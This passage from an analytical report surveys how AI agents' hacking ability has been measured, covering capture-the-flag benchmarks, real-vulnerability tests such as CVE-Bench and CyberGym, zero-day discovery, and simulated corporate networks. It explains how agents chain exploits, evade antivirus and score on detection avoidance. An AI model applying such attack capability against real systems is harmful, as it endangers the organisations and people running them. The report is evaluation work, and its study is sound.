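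o1 did worse than the October Claude here, although it had led on Cybench. It solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, against Claude's 90%. For apprentice tasks, the December document gives o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another. With 13 tasks in that round, 46% would be six of them, while 36% matches no whole number. Either way, the two models are too close to separate. OpenAI had also supplied an early version of o1 that struggled with tools, so the finished model may have been better.

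The longer series uses average success per attempt. UK AISI found that the best models completed under 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. Nearly all of the increase came after early 2024, which fits the other sets. The December 2024 scores are not comparable with these figures. Claude's 46% in that test was the share of apprentice tasks it solved at least once in ten tries, and its average per attempt must have been lower. Combining the two series would therefore make it look as if models barely improved in 2025.

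No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the two higher levels and 2.5 million at the two lower ones, so the 73% also reflects a higher token limit. The rise was still faster than on apprentice tasks, where the success rate took about two years to go from 9% to 50%.

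### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A test can only measure models whose ability falls within its range of difficulty. Models below that range all score close to zero. GPT-4o solved none of the 14 apprentice tasks, but a model able to solve 19% of such tasks would still solve none of the 14 about one time in 20. Partial credit helps tell low-scoring models apart. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 7.5% on Cybench, but they completed 20.5%, 15.2% and 11.7% of the subtasks, respectively.

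Within the range, a score still doesn't rise in step with ability. Imagine an agent that solves every Cybench challenge up to a certain first-solve time and nothing beyond it. The number of challenges it gains each time that limit doubles depends on how many happen to lie in between:

- From 8 to 16 minutes, it gains five challenges, or 12.5 points.
- From 16 to 32 minutes, it gains three, or 7.5 points.
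- From 32 to 64 minutes, it gains eight, or 20 points.
- From 512 to 1,024 minutes, it gains none.

Even if a model improved at a steady pace, its progress as measured by scores would appear to slow down, speed up and then stop, so researchers who want a growth rate first convert the scores into time horizons.

Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench with a high ceiling, "intended to remain relevant for years to come", but the best score rose from 17.5% to saturation in under two years. TakeoverBench, an independent website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4 at 38% in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% that September. By April 2026, Anthropic reported 100% for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every challenge in all ten attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, also had a perfect score.

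Those figures come from different set-ups. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of limits in its infrastructure, and the five it left out could be harder than average. But all 350 attempts at the other 35 succeeded, and Anthropic now considers the test too easy to reveal much about leading models. The test does not distinguish Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, for instance, although UK AISI found a clear difference between them on a simulated network.

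Mistakes in the test hardly affect scores when models solve a fifth of the challenges, but they start to matter when models solve nearly all of them. If correct answers to two of 35 challenges are marked wrong, an agent that solves all 35 scores 94%, and a reader may mistake the missing 6% for a limit of the model. Anthropic discovered that it had been marking some correct answers as wrong, and it revised its earlier scores.

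Live contests are one way to avoid saturation, because the organisers write new challenges each time. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in several elite events. In one of the hardest of the year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team that ranked third in the world. GPT-5 could not have memorised the solutions, since nobody had published the challenges before. But next year's model will face different challenges and opponents, so a series of placings shows progress relative to humans but not on a fixed scale.

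### What the puzzles leave out

These contests give the player a target. One typical UK AISI prompt gives a web address and asks the agent to find the flag there. A real attacker must first learn about an organisation, decide which of its systems to attack, and perhaps trick an employee into helping. US AISI listed these as gaps in its tests, along with writing malicious software, moving from machine to machine inside a network, and avoiding detection. The challenges have no defenders, so an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms.

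Capture-the-flag challenges also rarely require long plans. Some of UK AISI's 47 tasks did require planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. The October Claude solved most of these at non-expert level but failed all eight at apprentice level or above. The institute declined to draw strong conclusions because it had not designed the tasks to cover those skills thoroughly.

People who use the challenges accept most of this. Zhang and colleagues grant that a typical challenge exercises one skill in isolation, but they argue that well-chosen ones are good proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs contain flaws from the public CVE catalogue. Shao and colleagues argue, more modestly, that a model has to act over many steps to solve a challenge rather than pick an answer from a list. Automatic marking also made the tests practical for the two institutes, which had limited time with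 each model before its release.

The case for using these challenges was strongest when scores were low. An agent that failed every apprentice-level puzzle, even with a target chosen for it and no one trying to stop it, was unlikely to carry out a whole attack on a company unaided. A high score doesn't show that an agent could carry out such an attack, because it might still fail at a stage the puzzles skip. As the challenges became too easy for its models, Anthropic shifted its attention to finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

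## Testing on vulnerabilities in real software

To exploit a flaw in real software, an agent has to work through a program built for ordinary use, sometimes hundreds of thousands of lines long. If it succeeds, the same attack would work against anyone still running that version. Researchers first tested agents this way in 2024, on sets of about 15 flaws. Larger, repeatable tests followed in 2025, and within about a year the best scores on two of them rose from below 25% to above 80%.

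Real flaws are harder to score than puzzles because there is no flag, so the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack and how to detect it. The tester also has to rebuild the vulnerable version of the program, along with the old software it depends on, and confirm that the flaw still works there. For CVE-Bench, that took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. Testers leave out programs whose source code isn't public and flaws they fail to reproduce, which probably skews the sample towards simpler flaws.

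### GPT-4 with and without a description

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three studies between February and June 2024. The main score in each is pass@5.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024) tested ten models on 15 vulnerabilities in websites that the researchers had set up, so it falls between a puzzle and a test on real software. The researchers told the agent to hack each site, but not what the vulnerability was. The agent could control a browser, run commands and consult six documents about web hacking. GPT-4 solved 11 of the 15, GPT-3.5 solved one, and eight models that anyone can download solved none. Without the documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4 solved only about two.

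They also ran the GPT-4 agent on about 50 live websites that looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. That is a much lower yield than 11 out of 15, but nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had flaws, so we can't calculate a success rate.

In April the group moved on to 15 published flaws in real programs, including website plugins, Python packages and a tool for running software in isolated containers. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them when given the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it identified the correct flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them. The other nine models exploited none, even with the descriptions. According to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the agent was only 91 lines of code.

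The group suspected that a single agent gets stuck on its first idea. If it begins by trying to slip commands into a site's database, for instance, it keeps trying variations and never moves on to another kind of attack. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) therefore divided the work among eight agents. One explores the site and makes a plan, a second acts as manager, and six carry out the attacks, most of them specialists in one type of flaw. The GPT-4 team was tested on 14 published flaws without being given their descriptions, and it succeeded on 42%. A single GPT-4 agent had half that success rate, and teams built on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B had no successes.

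| Study (2024) | Flaws | Models | GPT-4 with description | GPT-4 without description | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test websites, February | 15 | 10 | not tested | 73% (43% per attempt) | $9.81 |
| One-day flaws, April | 15 | 10 | 87% (40% per attempt) | 7% | $8.80, with description |
| Agent teams, June | 14 | 3 | about 75%, single agent | 42% (18% per attempt) | $24.40, without description |

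The costs cover model fees, including those for failed attempts. The group estimated that a human expert paid $50 an hour would cost about $80, $25 and $75 respectively, based on rough guesses about how long each job takes.

Several flaws appear in both the April and the June sets, and one of them shows how much a description can help an attacker. A ticket-booking system called alf.io leaked a secret key to anyone who requested a particular address, so an attacker who knew the address had little left to do. GPT-4 exploited this flaw in April, when it had the description. The team of agents failed in June because nothing on the website mentioned the address.

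### What the critics said

Chris Rohlf, a former penetration tester, objected to the first two studies soon after each came out. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), he complained that Fang and colleagues had not described their test sites or compared GPT-4 with existing tools. One such tool, sqlmap, is free and has automated attacks on website databases for years. A language model that does the same job at greater expense adds little to an attacker's abilities.

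Rohlf's (2024) objection to the April study was more damaging. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, he found that the official database entries for 11 of the flaws linked to public exploits, most only a few lines long. The agent had web search, so it could have looked up the exploits and run them. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it only the description of one flaw, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

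Neither he nor anyone else could check what the agent had done, because the group had not released its prompts, code or logs. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which reviews these studies, notes that the background documents are also undisclosed. In an interview with Gregory (2024), Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology described language models as co-pilots that need human instructions, and wondered whether the agent had really worked without human intervention.

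Kang's group said that OpenAI had asked it not to publish the prompts, and offered the April ones on request. The June study addressed some of the other complaints. All the software flaws it tested dated from after GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers checked that the agents did not search for them online. Two standard scanning tools, ZAP and Metasploit, solved none of them. The scanners had also scored zero in April, though several of those flaws were of a kind they can't handle. But the group did not test sqlmap on its own, even though the June team's database specialist agent used it.

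GPT-4's 87% success rate measures, at most, the ability to find what is known about a flaw and use it to exploit the flaw. Rohlf was right that it does not measure the ability to write an exploit from a description. Even the more limited ability was new in early 2024. The other nine models scored zero on the same task, so public exploits alone cannot account for GPT-4's success.

The samples were also tiny. Calculated by the method used for the 2023 results, the 95% intervals are 60–98% for the 87% score and 18–71% for the 42% score. Henke reported that an earlier version of the June study had 15 flaws and a score of 53%. Even so, the evidence that having a description helps is strong. In the April study, the description made the difference between success and failure on at least 12 flaws, and chance would very rarely produce 12 results in the same direction. The evidence that teams beat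 single agents is weaker, because six flaws against three could easily be luck, although the team's advantage per attempt was larger, at about four to one.

### CVE-Bench, from 8% to 90%

In March 2025 the same group released a test that others could run. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) recreates 40 web applications with flaws that were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and score at least 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as taking the site offline, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as the administrator. A program running alongside each application checks for all eight, so nobody has to judge success by reading logs. The researchers also reproduced a working exploit for every flaw, which proves that each task is possible.

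GPT-4o was tested with three scaffolds and allowed up to 30 steps per attempt. The scaffold from Cybench did worst. Given a description of each flaw and five attempts, it exploited only one, or 2.5% of the tasks. It suits puzzles with a clear target, whereas a real application has to be explored first. The agent-team scaffold did better, largely because it used the SQL injection tool sqlmap well.

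A third scaffold, AutoGPT, unexpectedly did better without descriptions than with them. In one case, it found a weak login form that was easier to attack than the listed flaw. The grader counted this as a success, so a success does not always show that the agent found the listed flaw.

The reported top scores are inconsistent. The results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, but the introduction gives 13% as the best score with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which also uses CVE-Bench, lists the original scores without descriptions as 8%, apparently for one attempt, and 10% for several. The 8% is the best starting point for a trend because OpenAI's later figures also come from single attempts without descriptions.

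OpenAI's models then improved quickly. Peters, who studies how long a hacking task models can complete, reports 40% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming jobs, that November. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the November release, reports a rise from 53% to 80%. The two accounts are compatible, because the 53% seems to be for GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI released between the other two models.

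If OpenAI ran 34 tasks both times, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 11 points. The 40-point gain is nearly four times that, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Some of the gain could still come from better tooling rather than a better model.

After November, scores had little room to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 90% for that model in February 2026, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 tasks, so the scores differ by about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, and the company values the test mainly as a measure of consistency.

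There are two reasons to be careful with the 90%. First, an audit found problems in how the original version of CVE-Bench judged success, and its makers have since released corrected versions. The newest no longer counts uploading a file as success and requires the agent to run code on the server. OpenAI's February result comes from version 1.0. Second, the flaws became public in mid-2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, though GPT-4o could not have.

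### CyberGym, from 22% to 86%

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is far larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, including widely used software for video, networking and encryption. Collecting them did not take years of manual work because Google had already done much of it through its OSS-Fuzz service. OSS-Fuzz feeds random inputs to open-source programs until something crashes, a technique called fuzzing. It stores the input that caused each crash and keeps testing until the developers have fixed the flaw.

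An agent gets a description of a flaw, typically 24 words long, and the program's source code from before the fix. The median program has 387,491 lines. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw, and can try as often as its step limit allows. The grader runs the final input on both the old and the fixed versions of the program. If the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't, the agent has triggered the right flaw. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite.

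The method works only for flaws that cause a detectable crash, mostly memory errors in C or C++ programs. These are among the most dangerous flaws in practice, but they are very different from the web flaws in CVE-Bench. A crash is also only the first step of an attack, and turning it into control of the machine can take much longer.

In the first round of tests, which limited agents to 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 flaws, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Three models trained to repair software scored 2% or less, so skill at fixing ordinary bugs did not carry over to these tasks. Agents did best when a very short input could cause the crash. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was in about two thirds of the tasks.

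Wang and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the agent. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description of the flaw and 3.5% without one. Extra information, such as where the program crashed or the developers' fix, raised its score well above 9%. The setting that includes the fix resembles a common kind of one-day attack, in which someone studies a new patch to work out what it repaired.

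By June 2026 the scores had roughly quadrupled. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. If both OpenAI models attempted the full set of 1,507, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the four-point gap between them is probably not due to chance.

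To test whether models had memorised the answers, Wang and colleagues compared scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Chance could explain that drop, but with only 142 newer flaws, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. When GPT-4.1 had no description, it found 3.5% of the newer flaws, the same rate as for the whole set. These results suggest that memorisation mattered little in 2025. They don't apply to the models of 2026, which may have seen every flaw in CyberGym during training, since the newest dates from April 2025.

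Models may score much lower on new tasks than on older ones. In September 2026, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on its set for June to August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Flaws that were never public would be a stricter test, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment with some. It also notes that the lack of a published solution does not prove that a model has never seen one.

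### From a crash to a working exploit

Newer tests require a complete exploit, and scores on them are much lower. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 26% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% on one such test, ExploitGym, while both scored above 80% on CyberGym. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4% on ExploitGym in September. OpenAI obtained its highest scores for Astra with the public version's safeguards switched off, so those scores measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

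Anthropic returned to one-day flaws in 2026 with harder targets than Kang's group had used. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported that the model, without help, built working exploits for eight of them, each able to run an attacker's code. The researchers also tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code is not available. The 44% success rate on Firefox is hardly comparable with GPT-4's score in April 2024, which was about twice as high. Many of GPT-4's targets were obscure web programs with short exploits already online, whereas a browser is one of the most heavily defended programs on a computer. In a set of 25 one-day flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

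### Finding flaws nobody knew about

Finding vulnerabilities is a separate skill from exploiting them. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so testers can count what an agent finds but not what it misses. Contamination matters much less, though. Testers have obtained useful figures both by planting flaws in real programs, which lets them count misses too, and by searching current software for genuine flaws.

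DARPA, the US military's research agency, took the first approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems in the August 2024 semifinal found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). In the final a year later, seven teams' systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, compared with one in the semifinal.

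The average task in the final cost about $152. Teams had much larger computing budgets than in the semifinal, so part of the improvement came from spending more. The two rounds also used different planted flaws, and the weaker teams had been eliminated before the final. Most of the progress was in finding flaws, while the share of found flaws that the systems patched rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final. The contest is also a poor measure of language models alone, since the systems combined them with fuzzing and other conventional tools.

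The best-known early discovery in a real program came from Google's agent Big Sleep, which grew out of a research scaffold called Project Naptime. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The agent had started from a recent change to the code and looked for similar mistakes nearby. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then failed to find the same flaw in 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, but they thought a fuzzer tailored to SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. This single find shows that such a discovery was possible in 2024, but we can't tell how often the agent would succeed without knowing how many searches failed.

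Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring a rate in 2025, when they ran the same scaffold, with no hints, on the current versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. The projects contain 1,748 separate programs to attack, so GPT-5 found about one new flaw for every 80 programs. Its threefold lead over GPT-4.1 is similar to its lead on the main CyberGym test, where it scored a little over twice as high. This suggests that CyberGym measures a skill that is useful outside the test. However, GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting, so the comparison is not purely between models.

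Agents found nine more zero-days by accident. While trying to reproduce an old flaw, they sometimes crashed the fixed version of the program as well, and some of those crashes came from flaws still present in the latest release. On average, the nine flaws had existed for at least 969 days.

The numbers for 2026 are much larger. Forescout, a security company, writes that Anthropic's Project Glasswing has identified thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, using a model that the public can't access. In Forescout's own, smaller tests that year, every model completed the vulnerability research tasks, and half produced working exploits. Its researchers also found four new flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages login pages for public Wi-Fi, including one they had missed when examining it by hand. Neither the Glasswing total nor the OpenNDS result includes a count of unsuccessful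 searches, so neither can be compared with GPT-5's rate of one in 80.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a repeatable test built from 920 known flaws in 139 projects. The agent has to find the flaw, prove it exists with an input that triggers it, and write a patch.

### The pace compared with puzzles

Tests on real software provide little evidence of how fast models improved in 2023 and 2024. Kang's group used versions of GPT-4 throughout and compared them mostly with much weaker models. None of the three studies tested Claude or Gemini, or retested the same flaws with a later model. The capture-the-flag results therefore remain the main evidence of progress before 2025.

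The two kinds of test can be compared from 2025 onward. The scores below are for one attempt, and in the CVE-Bench tests the models were not given descriptions of the vulnerabilities.

| Period | Cybench (puzzles) | CVE-Bench (real web flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | about 8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 55% | GPT-5-Codex: about 53% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: about 82% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 80% |

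The models come from different companies and the set-ups differ, so the close match is partly coincidence. But scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag puzzles show the same jump, from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while OpenAI's CVE-Bench scores for the two models rose from 40% to 80%. A flaw in one test would not explain a rise in both, so the progress of late 2025 was real and not confined to puzzles.

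Tests on real flaws and tests on puzzles differ most in how much skill they suggest models still lack. In April 2024, GPT-4 looked far better on real flaws, exploiting 87% of one-day flaws but solving only 5% of the university challenges, because the descriptions and public exploits gave it much of what it needed. By 2026 the difference had reversed. Models had saturated Cybench by April, but five months later the strongest model that OpenAI had released still failed more than half of ExploitGym.

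## Testing on whole simulated networks

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, but the data worth stealing is often on another. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test the rest of the attack. In April 2026, UK AISI reported the first model to complete its 32-step corporate range, and by November two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run that finished. Models, including some of these, have scored lower on ranges with decoys, simulated defenders or tight time limits.

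### Why long chains are hard

Each step in a range depends on earlier ones. A password found on the third machine may open the ninth, so the agent has to keep it through hours of output and recognise where it fits. In long runs the scaffold condenses older material, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes for UK AISI's range, and the agent may lose any detail the summary leaves out. The agent also has to recover from its errors. If it wrongly rules out a machine early on, it may spend the rest of the run looking elsewhere.

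Even an agent that is good at every step will usually fail if it can't retry. With a 90% chance at each of 32 independent steps, its chance of finishing is

0.9^32 ≈ 0.034, or about 3%

With two tries at each step, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps rises to 0.99^32, or about 72%. With three tries, the chance of finishing is about 97%.

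These figures assume that the agent notices each failure and that the next try is as likely to work as the first. If the agent lacks the necessary knowledge, trying again won't help. But a different approach may succeed where the first one failed. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which GPT-5.5 attacked the same messaging server. It failed with a standard hacking toolkit in one run, but got in with an exploit it wrote itself in the other.

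The figures also assume that failed tries have no consequences, which is true only if nobody is watching. If each failed try has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the attack down, then each try has a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of discovery. The agent can retry after an undetected failure, so it gets past each step with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then about 18% even with unlimited retries, compared with close to 100% without the defender.

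### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, UK AISI's corporate range, an agent starts by scouting the network and ends by taking it over completely. Along the way it has to steal login details, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this.

GPT-4o's results are at the low end. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, GPT-4o's curve flattens early in UK AISI's graph of progress against tokens used, while the curves for the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens. UK AISI stopped GPT-4o's runs at 10 million tokens and allowed the models in the table below up to 100 million. It tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early one for its April report and a newer one for its May update.

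| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | shown only on a graph | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | shown only on a graph | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs per model are only enough to distinguish the model with the most completions from the one with the fewest. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three completions against six would still appear about 37% of the time. Under the same assumption, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview, none against six, would appear only about 1% of the time.

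The second range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence that the newer version had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. According to UK AISI, the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so.

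The April version got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. Later evidence suggests that such equipment is not a special barrier. In tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory, models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment (Townsend 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

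The newer Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones 60% of the time, but completed all seven steps of Cooling Tower only 30% of the time. These rates correspond to average success rates of about 98% and 84% per step. Designers choose what counts as a step, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI made several harder ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders analysed how an attacker might approach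 the network and followed many recommended defensive practices.

They also planted no route for the agent to find. In the earlier ranges, the designers had deliberately left a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal. In Zero Energy, nobody could be sure in advance that a route existed, so if every model had failed, the cause could have been either weak models or an unbreakable network.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
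|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost a little over $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its median cost of $168 would pay for 40 minutes of a human expert's work at the $250 an hour that Chauvin assumed in 2023.

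Besides running existing tools, the two models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own. UK AISI had not seen this before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which luck cannot explain. The 95% interval for its success rate, calculated by the same method as for the 2023 studies, is 74% to 100%. But it attacked the same network, Zero Energy, in every run, so the interval applies only to that network. Another network built with equal care might have an easier path or no usable path.

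Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out, the results do not reflect what the models do in public use.
- No defenders were active. Nobody investigated an alarm or cut off a stolen account during attacks that typically lasted most of a day or longer, so the agents could retry freely.
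- A mistake in the set-up gave the agents a foothold inside the network that the designers had not intended. UK AISI discloses it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The foothold is the hardest of these to assess. Because of it, the runs do not measure how the models would have done from the intended starting point, and the builders' work on keeping attackers out may have mattered less than they planned. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access was not enough to make the network easy. The agent also started inside the network in UK AISI's two earlier ranges, but that was intentional.

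Adding defenders is the obvious next improvement. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests now probably need people or systems that can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Two ranges with different defenders would be hard to compare, even if their networks were identical.

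### Ranges where strong models did worse

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has a private set of scenarios called CyScenarioBench. The company starts from real incidents, extracts the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new networks around those decisions, with several possible routes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be deceived. In some scenarios, the agent must find login details in a recorded meeting.

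GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, completed none of the scenarios, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it often found a plausible way in, then lost track of the plan or stuck to an assumption that had proved wrong. It did much better on single tasks, scoring 86% on network security and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of ten scenarios at least once. The earlier zero no longer describes the best models, though it remains useful as a point on the trend.

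One skill shows no such progress. On Irregular's single tasks, the scores of the same three models were:

| Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

The set of tasks is small (22 in the latest round), and Irregular may have changed it between rounds. But an undefended range does not test the ability to avoid detection, so GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy every time and still be fairly easy to catch.

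AgentCyberRange, from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, is public and has 156 machines across eight ranges. Of these machines, 113 are decoys that are not on any route to the goal. Some ranges have antivirus software, machines that restart periodically and cut off the attacker's access, or a simulated defender that responds to repeated failed logins and noisy scanning. Agents got at most 500 steps and two hours.

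Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, breaking into an average of 31.7% of the target machines over three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into 15.0%, excluding 12 runs that it refused to continue for safety reasons. GPT-5.5 broke into 43.9% of the targets in at least one of its three runs, so its results varied a good deal from run to run.

The agents wasted many steps on decoys and failed to use the access they had already gained. In one range, the intended route led through a company wiki that held a password for the server with the company's source code. Agents broke into the machine running the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the password. Finding the flaws was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-5.5 took only 46.3% of the targets even when Liu and colleagues gave it a map of the network and named the specific weaknesses.

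The agents adapted to some defences. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they altered the file and got back in. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots (fake services that exist only to expose intruders) and triggered warnings in the logs.

AgentCyberRange also has a separate test of breaking into a network from outside, a stage that UK AISI's earlier ranges skip. The test contains 110 flaws in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws per run on average, but over three runs it exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. The second figure is arguably more worrying because an attacker needs just one way in, although many web flaws do not give control of the server.

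### Why the results differ

GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in 30% of its runs on The Last Ones. It scored 31.7% on AgentCyberRange's networks, but that figure is the share of target machines it broke into, which gives credit for partial progress. Measured by the share of runs that ended in full takeover, it did considerably worse on AgentCyberRange than on The Last Ones.

The time limit explains part of that. UK AISI's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so all 23 successful runs would have failed under a two-hour limit. GPT-5.5's runs on AgentCyberRange lasted 85 minutes on average and used about 37 million tokens, well under the 100 million that UK AISI allows on The Last Ones. Larger budgets generally raise scores. The models Liu and colleagues tested also predate GPT-6 Astra, so 31.7% isn't necessarily the best that models could do by December 2026.

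Design matters too, and comparing two models on the same pair of tests shows how:

| Model | CyScenarioBench | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on Zero Energy than on CyScenarioBench, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on it. This is probably because Zero Energy is a single network with perhaps one or two decisive obstacles. A model scores 0% if it can't get past them and 100% if it reliably can. CyScenarioBench averages over ten scenarios of varying difficulty, so its score rises more gradually. The jump from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy therefore makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was, but the score on CyScenarioBench still doubled, so the improvement was large.

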